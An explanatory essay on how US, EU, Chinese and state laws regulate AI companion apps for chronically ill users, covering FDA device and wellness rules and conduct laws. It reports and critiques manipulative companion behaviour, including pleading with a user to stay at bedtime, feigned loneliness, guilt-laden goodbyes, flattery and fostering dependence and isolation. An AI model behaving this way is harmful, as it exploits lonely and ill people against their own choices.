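US law defines a medical device by its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker offers it for. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A rocking chair sold as furniture is not a device, but it could become one if the shop advertised it as a treatment for sciatica.

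The FDA infers a product's intended use mainly from the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements, but it can also consider how the product works. A disclaimer that an app does not give medical advice won't protect a company that advertises the app as a cure for migraine.

In 2016 Congress excluded software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, as long as that purpose is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. It also covers some low-risk products that do mention a disease.

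A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that these two groups have different legal positions. Software that encourages a healthy life without reference to disease is excluded by law from the definition of a device, and only Congress could end that exclusion. Software that relates healthy habits to a chronic disease may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against it, a choice it could reverse by rewriting its guidance. Since the exclusion applies only to software, a tabletop robot sold for relaxation may also depend on the FDA's choice not to enforce the rules.

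The January revision mainly affected wearable sensors. *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, an analysis by the law firm Honigman, concludes that the revision gave companies some extra flexibility but was not a wholesale change.

### One pain companion, four claims

Suppose a company has built a companion that chats about anything, remembers what users tell it, teaches breathing exercises and helps people plan their week. The company is considering four descriptions for its website.

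| Claim | Likely position under the January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| "Good company at any hour, and help to relax" | Not a device |
| "Coaches relaxation and gentle activity, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with chronic pain" | Perhaps a device, but the FDA would not enforce the device rules |
| "Reduces disability from back pain" | A device, outside the guidance |
| "Tells you how much pain medicine to take" | A device, outside the guidance, with more dangerous mistakes |

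The FDA lists relaxation and stress management among the general wellness claims in its guidance, but doesn't mention companionship or loneliness. Still, loneliness is not a disease, so a product that offers only companionship probably doesn't meet the definition of a medical device.

If the first claim names an illness, as in "Good company for people with fibromyalgia," it seems to fall outside the FDA's wellness guidance. It refers to a disease, which the FDA does not allow in its first group of wellness claims, and it doesn't link a healthy habit to that disease, as the second group requires. This alone would not make the companion a device, because the company still hasn't claimed to treat anything.

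The second claim follows the FDA's wording closely because a wellness claim about a disease must say that a healthy choice "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The FDA's examples don't include chronic pain. The closest is software that coaches people with migraine in breathing and relaxation skills.

Scientific publications or professional bodies must also support the link between the habit and the disease. The company would have to cite research showing that activity and relaxation matter in chronic pain, but it wouldn't have to show that its companion gets anyone to relax or move. The FDA states in the guidance that a product's inclusion does not establish that the product is safe or effective. A patient who reads "may help living well with chronic pain" could easily assume that somebody has checked whether the companion is safe and effective.

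The third claim is about improving a medical condition, much like the FDA's example of a product that "helps treat an anxiety disorder", which falls outside general wellness. The company would then have three main routes to market. It could seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its companion is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device. If no such device existed and the risk was low or moderate, it could ask for De Novo classification, which creates a new category. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. For a new kind of therapy, the company would probably need to run a clinical trial.

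The fourth claim is the easiest to classify because the FDA lists medication dosing as an example of a treatment decision that puts a product outside general wellness. Congress has also excluded some software from the definition of a medical device if it helps clinicians make decisions, but that exclusion does not cover software that advises patients.

### When the conversation goes beyond the claim

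Unlike a recorded relaxation course, a companion can go beyond its advertised purpose. A companion advertised only for conversation might work out a schedule for coming off pregabalin if a user asks. The FDA expects everything a user sees to match the stated purpose, and its guidance lists functions as well as advertisements that can take a product out of the wellness category. One such reply probably wouldn't show that the company intended to sell a dosing tool. The FDA would have a better case if the companion gave these schedules regularly and the company knew.

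Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns that the new text contains ambiguities. One that matters for companions is in a passage about products that measure the body, where the FDA writes that a product is not a wellness product if it refers to specific diseases or prompts users to take specific clinical action. Read literally and applied to all products, this would rule out the FDA's own migraine example. It could also discourage developers from letting a companion tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance because it might be a heart attack. The FDA is unlikely to object to such a warning, but a cautious lawyer might advise making it vaguer, and someone could die as a result.

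A product with an acceptable claim must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether it uses an intervention or technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of products that fail are physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and electrical brain stimulation. The third question is broad enough to include a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, but the guidance includes no instruction to test for that or for emotional dependence.

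### What the FDA's advisers wanted from an AI therapist

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, how the agency should assess AI that treats mental illness. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription product built on a large language model, for adults aged 22 and over who had major depression and were not in therapy. The patient in the scenario had repeatedly refused to see a therapist but was willing to try software.

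According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members thought such a product could bring therapy to people sooner, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse. They thought the label should make clear that the therapist is not human, give crisis information and warn against overuse. They also suggested that the software could monitor and limit screen time.

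The panel doubted that a waiting list was a suitable comparison for trials. If disability fell more among patients using a pain companion than among those on a waiting list, the reason might be the companion's exercises or simply its company.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members also wanted trials to measure daily functioning and to count how often the software missed signs of danger. They wanted companies to keep tracking engagement and possible overuse once a product was on sale. Heavy use could mean patients are sticking to their treatment or have become dependent on it. Bradley Karlin, who spoke about how insurers assess these products, said they worry that generative AI could increase engagement without improving health.

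Members also worried about unhealthy parasocial relationships, one-sided attachments to someone or something that cannot return them. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose attachments to AI tools had undermined their plans to see more people. These were clinical anecdotes, but a trial measuring only depression could miss this effect.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, agreed that users bond with such tools and argued that a well-designed product should direct this bond towards treatment rather than companionship. Tom Maddox, a panel member, doubted that reminding people they are talking to software is enough to stop them trusting it too much, and suggested that regulators may need to limit what such systems can do.

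The FDA then asked about selling the product without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and extending it to several conditions related to sadness. The panel considered each version riskier than the last. The final version would serve people who feel sad and have never seen a clinician about it, as is true of many users of ordinary companions. Unlike ordinary companions, the hypothetical product would need the FDA's permission because it would claim to diagnose and treat its users.

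### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate these devices. The paper sets no policy. On the paper's web page, the FDA says it has not addressed whether existing law would let it do everything the paper describes.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper would rate risk on two axes. One concerns what the software does, and has four levels. The other concerns how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. A pain companion with a medical purpose could reach all four levels on the first axis:

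1. It explains what pacing is (non-directive).
2. It tells a man to walk for ten minutes today (action-directing).
3. It changes his exercise programme under a physiotherapist's supervision (action-taking with supervision).
4. It changes the programme with nobody checking (fully autonomous).

The second axis depends on the patient as well as the advice. Walking for ten minutes is minor for most people with an old back injury, but it could cause a serious setback in someone with ME/CFS.

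According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also suggests that software for patients may need stronger controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less likely to notice mistakes.

Neither axis directly covers harm from a user's relationship with a companion. A companion could give correct advice about pain every night for a year while its user gradually stopped talking to his wife. Rating the consequences of wrong advice would not reveal this, so a regulator would also have to assess how people are affected by relying on a companion whose advice is correct.

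The FDA models its approach to testing on doctors' training. The first step would resemble an exam, with standard sets of questions that check a product's medical knowledge and whether it behaves safely. The second step, "clinical confirmation", might mean running the product on real patients' records, having people act as patients, or letting it work in the background without anyone acting on its answers. Some products might need a full prospective study.

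The FDA would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. This matters for companions because a company's instructions, a memory and a warmer personality can all change how the same model responds to a symptom.

After a product goes on sale, its maker might repeat the tests regularly and have clinicians review a sample of conversations. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has described this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring could detect dependence, which may take months to develop, but only if someone looks for it. Clinicians reading conversations would take away some of the privacy that draws people to companions.

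More than 500 comments came in, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for objective criteria and worked examples because the line between informing and directing someone is hard to draw. It agrees with the FDA that an instruction is still an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added. It opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it, and contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a clinic visit with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

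The Chamber also wants the FDA to weigh needless referrals as well as missed emergencies, since both can harm patients.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised several digital therapeutics, meaning software marketed as a treatment for a disease, but the established ones deliver content that people prepared in advance. In 2021 it authorised EaseVRx (now RelieVRx), a virtual-reality programme for chronic low back pain that teaches skills from cognitive behavioural therapy over eight weeks. In its trial of 179 people, 66% of those who used it reported that their pain had fallen by more than 30%, compared with 41% of those given a two-dimensional programme without the therapy. The FDA has since authorised prescription apps for depression and for preventing migraine.

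By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that, according to the health department, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but none with generative AI. Generative pain coaches such as Solace therefore have no authorised equivalent. In 2022, the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Wysa's coach for people with chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. This designation speeds up review but does not permit a company to sell a product as a treatment.

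UpDoc, a diabetes app, seems to contradict the health department's statement. Its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model. According to the FDA's decision summary, a clinician sets a plan for adjusting insulin and a conversational agent helps the patient follow it. The clearance letter is dated December 23, 2025, according to a copy published by Innolitics, a consultancy.

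The FDA judged UpDoc equivalent to an older insulin dose calculator, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, so it did not have to go through the route for new kinds of device. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that a fixed algorithm works out the dose while the language model handles the conversation. The FDA may therefore count UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface. That would reconcile its clearance with the health department's statement, although the agency does not appear to have explained this publicly.

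A pain companion that advised on medicines could divide the work in the same way. The language model would ask about pain and side effects, and fixed rules set by the patient's doctor would decide what to recommend. The patient could still be harmed if the model misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", so the app should read the number back before using it. UpDoc's clearance covers help with insulin and is not evidence that a companion is good for lonely people.

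The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) also lets selected companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data as patients use them, according to MedTech Dive. The pilot runs alongside a Medicare payment experiment and covers musculoskeletal conditions and behavioural health, among other areas. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through telephone calls with an AI voice.

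Such calls could reach housebound people who can't use an app, much as volunteers' calls do. But being accepted into the pilot does not authorise a product, and a company would still need a comparison group, ideally one that received calls from a person, to show how much its product helps.

### The European Union, Germany and Britain

European regulators also start with the maker's purpose, but they differ in how much evidence they require. EU device law covers software intended to treat or alleviate a disease and excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Companies must produce a clinical evaluation of any device, though it can sometimes rely on published studies of an equivalent product. If software gives information for decisions about treatment, an independent body must normally check the evidence before the software goes on sale. The pain companion's third and fourth claims would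 make it a device in the EU, but the first would not.

Germany has further requirements for apps that public health insurance pays for. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe apps from a government list, which includes programmes for back pain. To be listed, an app needs European device certification, and its maker must show in a comparative study that the app improves patients' health or how well they manage their illness and care. A company with promising early data can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while it completes the study.

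This is a stricter test than a wellness claim faces in the United States, but it doesn't resolve all of the FDA advisers' concerns. Many of the German trials compared an app only with a waiting list or usual care.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides whether software is a medical device. Under its 2025 guidance on mental health technology, the answer depends on both the product's purpose and what it does, so an app that tailors treatment may be regulated as a device when one that only displays fixed advice is not. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which products to use. It can recommend a promising product for a limited period while researchers collect more evidence. In 2023 it did this for several digital therapies for depression and anxiety, to be used with support from a trained practitioner.

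### Ill users of products that make no medical claim

Two companies might sell identical companions to identical groups of people with back pain. If one advertises that its companion reduces disability, it has to pay for a trial and wait for the FDA, while the other can advertise good company and start selling immediately. If the second company later finds that its companion helps people move more, it has a reason not to say so, because advertising the benefit would bring the companion under the device rules. The least tested products may then be the easiest for patients to find.

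Several speakers at the FDA's meeting raised similar objections. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that people use as mental health tools but companies market as something else. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the FDA's distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed, because the categories overlap and a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave, who runs Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate companions as medical devices. Her colleague Luis Gil Abinader later told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of companions whether or not companies market them for health.

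The main objection to regulating products by who uses them is that almost every product would be covered. If an app had a million adult users who were typical of Americans, about 240,000 of them would have chronic pain, and the same would be true of a radio station or crossword website with an audience that size. To learn how many of its users were ill, a company would have to ask about their health, which many would rather not share. And if every companion needed a clinical trial, small companies might stop making them, leaving people who talk to one from their beds with fewer choices or none.

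Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the panel that existing rules already deal with the major risks of these products. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His company relies heavily on telling users, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose them and that they should also see a professional. Zuckerman doubted that warnings would work on people who already avoid therapy, a description that fits the patient in the FDA's scenario.

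Authorisation could also harm patients. A poorly tested companion that has been authorised could be worse than one that everybody knows is untested. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that companies might use authorisation as a defence when people they had harmed sought compensation.

The reply succeeds against a rule based only on who uses a product, but there are other ways to decide whether a product is a medical device. A company that advertises on fibromyalgia forums, asks new users to list their medicines and has its companion suggest changes to their treatment has shown what its product is for, even if the website mentions only friendship. The FDA can already consider a product's design and functions when it judges intended use. Giving them more weight would cover this company's product but not a general chatbot that some patients like.

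That would still not cover a companion that gives no medical advice but keeps a man with back pain talking until four every morning. A trial of whether it treats his pain would be irrelevant, because its maker has never claimed that it does. He needs protection from being kept up, and so do healthy users, so a rule for all companions would suit him better than a medical licence for a few.

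## Laws on how companions may treat users

Device law depends mainly on what a company claims its companion can do, whereas conduct law depends on how the companion behaves. A company that promises only companionship could still break a conduct law if its companion pleads with users to stay when they say goodnight.

China, the European Union and a growing number of US states now regulate how companions may treat users. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws with the same basic structure, in which a few duties apply to all users and a longer list applies only to minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). In most of these states, an ill adult therefore gets much less protection than a healthy 17-year-old.

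### Who each duty protects

The table sorts the main duties by the behaviour they target. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025, California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026 and China's measures on 15 July 2026. Oregon's SB 1546, Washington's HB 2225 and a second New York law, which covers only minors, take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | China | New York | California (SB 243) | Oregon | Washington |
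|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is an AI | Everyone | Everyone, at the start and every 3 hours | Everyone, if a reasonable person could be misled | Everyone, if a reasonable person could be misled | Everyone, at the start and every 3 hours |
| Respond to suicidal thoughts | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Avoid manipulation | Everyone | Minors | No rule | Minors | Minors |
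| Curb long use | Everyone, by a reminder every 2 hours | No separate rule | Minors, by a break reminder every 3 hours | Minors, by a break reminder every 3 hours | No separate rule |
| Give named groups extra protection | Minors and older people | Minors | Minors | Minors | Minors |

These laws also differ in which products they cover. California and Washington define a companion partly by whether it can sustain a relationship, so a general assistant may count even if it isn't marketed as a friend. According to DLA Piper (2026), Connecticut's law covers any AI model that simulates human conversation, apart from some business uses, and its companion rules start on 1 January 2027.

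### China's rules on dependence and distress

China's measures cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. They exclude customer service, question-answering and work tools that don't do this. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains the full text in Japanese translation.

Companies may not aim to replace users' social contact, control them psychologically or make them dependent. A companion also may not cater to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. This is close to a ban on harmful sycophancy, but it is unclear whether a company must cause both harms to break the rule. In City-Yuwa's translation, it seems that the company must cause both. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic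 Information Daily, 2026) summarises the rule as treating each as a separate offence.

A companion must also stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without trying to keep them talking. If the company notices signs of excessive dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. The company must let users copy their chat history and, if it can, give notice before closing the service.

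The government changed several rules after publishing a draft, which appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025).

| Situation | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user clearly intends suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact, with no required takeover |
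| Registration | Minors and older people must name a guardian or emergency contact | Companies must ask every user for this information |
| Simulating an older user's relatives | Banned | No ban |
| More than two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, every two hours |

Dropping the human takeover was probably wise. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger who suddenly appears in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). A companion could still offer to connect the user to a person and wait for an answer.

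The rule on emergency contacts could cause problems for isolated people. A man who has outlived his friends may have nobody to name, and a woman whose only regular visitor is an abusive son may have to name him. The measures don't specify what a company should do in either case.

For older users, companies must give guidance on healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The draft would have barred a company from selling the woman with dementia a device that imitated her daughter Ruth, but the final text bans virtual relatives only for minors. This allows an 80-year-old widower who understands what he is doing to talk to a simulation of his wife, but it also removes the draft's protection for older people who can no longer tell a simulation from the real person.

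### What happened when the measures took effect

China's two most popular AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas users had built on them around 15 July. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), users had only ten days' notice. Some mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners. Doubao's owner directed its users to a separate companion app, and many smaller services kept running.

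The measures encourage companionship for older people and support for people with special needs, and they didn't order the two companies to remove every persona. But a company that can't tell where comfort becomes unlawful dependence may find it safest to remove the feature. The rule against dependence would then cause a sudden loss for someone who had relied on a persona through two years of illness, and the risk of such a loss is what makes dependence dangerous.

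Companies must assess a service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, which may show up only in figures that are a poor guide to harm, such as hours of use.

Fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. That is trivial for a large company, so the power to shut down a service is a much stronger deterrent.

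### What US states require for adults

Adults in the 11 states mostly get a notice and a referral to crisis help. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require companions to remind users of any age every three hours that they are talking to an AI, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Connecticut and Washington require these reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require regular reminders only for minors.

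All the laws require a plan for responding when someone mentions suicide or self-harm. Oregon's is the most demanding for adults, because a companion must offer extra help if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Operators must base this help on clinical best practice, but the law doesn't define it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) warns that because people may not state suicidal intent openly, Oregon's duty to detect it could lead companies to infer it from private conversations.

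The rules on manipulation closely match the tactics researchers have found in companion apps. Under Oregon's law, a companion may not answer a minor's goodbye with simulated loneliness or distress, or try to make them feel guilty. Washington's list of banned tactics for minors also includes encouraging isolation from family, discouraging breaks and presenting purchases as necessary to continue the relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes similar limits for minors in Connecticut.

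New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In September, California added time limits for minors and a requirement to alert parents to a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

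MultiState notes that some states apply certain restrictions to everyone to avoid verifying ages. General consumer laws may also protect adults. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. But Just Security finds no US statute for adults that resembles China's general rule against inducing dependence.

Two exemptions in Oregon's law matter particularly to patients. The law excludes software used solely to support the care of patients or residents in a facility, so it might not cover a companion that a nursing home buys for its ill or frail residents. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) also shows that Oregon exempts all stand-alone voice assistants, whereas California and Washington exempt them only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses. An Oregonian who uses a voice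 assistant because their hands hurt too much to type could therefore have less protection than someone who types to a chatbot.

People harmed by a violation in California or Oregon can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the first law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Sick people may not have the energy for a lawsuit, so public enforcement is likely to matter more to patients. All these state laws face federal opposition. ABA Journal describes a December 2025 executive order that aims to curb state regulation of AI and sets up a task force to challenge it in court.

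### The EU's vulnerability ban and limits on AI therapy

The EU's AI Act names disability as a reason for protection. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if three things are true:

1. The system exploits that vulnerability.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
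3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The company need not have intended the distortion. The Act uses the definition of disability in EU accessibility law, which covers long-term physical and mental impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder people from taking part in society. Severe chronic pain could qualify, but a broken wrist probably would not. It is less clear whether loneliness counts as a "social situation".

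The requirement of significant harm is hard to meet. A companion that used a disabled man's fear of being alone to make him spend his savings might meet it. Keeping him up for an extra ten minutes probably would not, although doing so every night for a year might. Another part of Article 5 bans seriously harmful manipulation of anyone, ill or well. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

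Some US states restrict AI therapy instead. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or talk to clients as a therapist. Rhode Island passed similar limits in June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) and a summary by Orrick, another law firm.

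These laws regulate both what companies claim about a product and what the product does. Listening to someone complain about pain is not therapy, but a coach that uses exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy to treat a user's depression might be providing it. Companies therefore have another reason to call their product a friend. A patient in Illinois could lose access to a tested coach but still be able to use an untested companion.

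### One night with a 55-year-old woman in pain

Suppose a woman of 55 has had back pain for nine years and lives alone. At nine one night in January 2027, she opens her companion app, which is plainly labelled as an AI. At midnight she says she is going to bed. The companion replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays. At two she writes that she would rather be dead than have another year like this. She stays on the app until half past three.

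- **China:** The companion must make clear that it is an AI and remind her of the time at eleven, one and three. At midnight it must let her go. After her message at two, it should comfort her and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that she is about to harm herself, the company must intervene and contact the person she named. She is probably too young for the rules on older users, since Chinese law generally counts people as elderly from 60.
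- **New York:** The app must tell her that it is an AI at nine, midnight and three, and refer her to crisis help at two. The new ban on manipulative features doesn't apply to her.
- **Washington:** She gets the same notices and a crisis referral. If she asks whether the companion is human, it apparently must not say yes. Gluck does not limit this rule to minors, though Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes it among the protections for them.
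- **California:** The company probably owes her no further notice, because nobody would mistake the app for a person. It must refer her to crisis help.
- **Oregon:** The duties are the same as in California, with further help if she keeps expressing suicidal thoughts.
- **European Union:** The company must ensure she knows it is an AI, unless that is obvious. The plea at midnight is illegal only if it meets the test of serious harm. The AI Act contains no specific duty to refer her to a crisis line.

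Only China's rules clearly forbid the companion from keeping her in the conversation when she tries to leave at midnight, and only the EU's ban takes her illness into account. None of these laws specifically requires the companion to ask whether her pain has changed or to help her plan to see a friend.

### Whether ill adults need rules of their own

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that China was wrong to sort users only by age in its measures. They want special protection for people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems, who they think are more easily misled by a companion or made dependent on it. Under China's Civil Code, whether someone can make legal decisions already depends on mental condition as well as age.

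One proposal is modelled on the rule that banks must check whether an investment suits a customer. Before a user could unlock a customised partner or immersive role-play, the company would assess their risk using questionnaires, their behaviour and any medical report they chose to provide. Low-risk users would get ordinary safeguards, and others might get time limits or stronger warnings. The company could close the riskiest features to high-risk users who had nobody to look out for them. Users could challenge the result and have a person review it.

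Pain alone would not qualify the 55-year-old for protection. There is a case for protecting her too, because someone who can't easily go out has fewer alternatives to a companion that treats her badly. If the law protects a healthy teenager from a companion that pretends to suffer when he leaves, it seems arbitrary not to protect her.

One objection to protective laws is that they are paternalistic, since being ill does not make an adult incompetent. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, describes US law as leaving the form and depth of intimacy with an AI to the user, and intervening mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft, by contrast, treated users as vulnerable and tried to protect them more broadly. Dong and Wang say that their proposed assessments should not normally exclude anyone, and that a user's contact person should only assist. Yet their proposed clause would require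 the contact's consent before a company offered companionship to someone with a mental health problem, so a woman with depression would need permission from, say, her sister to talk to a companion chatbot.

This objection applies to limits on her choices, but not to limits on what the company may do to her. She had already decided to go to bed at midnight, and a ban on pleading would have helped her do so.

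The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a company can't protect ill people as a class without finding out who is ill, which many users would rather keep private. Dong and Wang would bar companies from using the assessments for commercial profiling or pricing. But a leak or a change of owner could still expose a list of lonely people and their diagnoses, which would be valuable to anyone who wanted to exploit those people.

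Companies would also misjudge who is ill or in pain. A woman who writes about pain every day may be a carer or a novelist, and a man with severe arthritis may talk only about football. Dong and Wang acknowledge that diagnoses go out of date and mental states fluctuate, so they propose repeated assessments. These would catch more changes but require more monitoring.

A rule that covers everyone avoids most of these problems. If Oregon extended its ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes to adults, a company would not need to know who was ill, and healthy users would lose nothing of value. But extending every rule for minors to adults would go too far. Washington's bans on romantic bonds and on prompting users to return for emotional support could stop a companion from offering an adult a relationship she wants, or from asking how her scan went. Vague wording could also make companies remove useful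 features, as it may have done in China. Gluck told Levy that New York's new law doesn't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

Some protections depend on a person's condition, such as alerting a carer when someone with dementia falls. A company could offer these as settings that the user, or someone legally acting for them, turns on. A user could name a friend to call in an emergency and decide what the companion may tell that friend, without giving the company a diagnosis.
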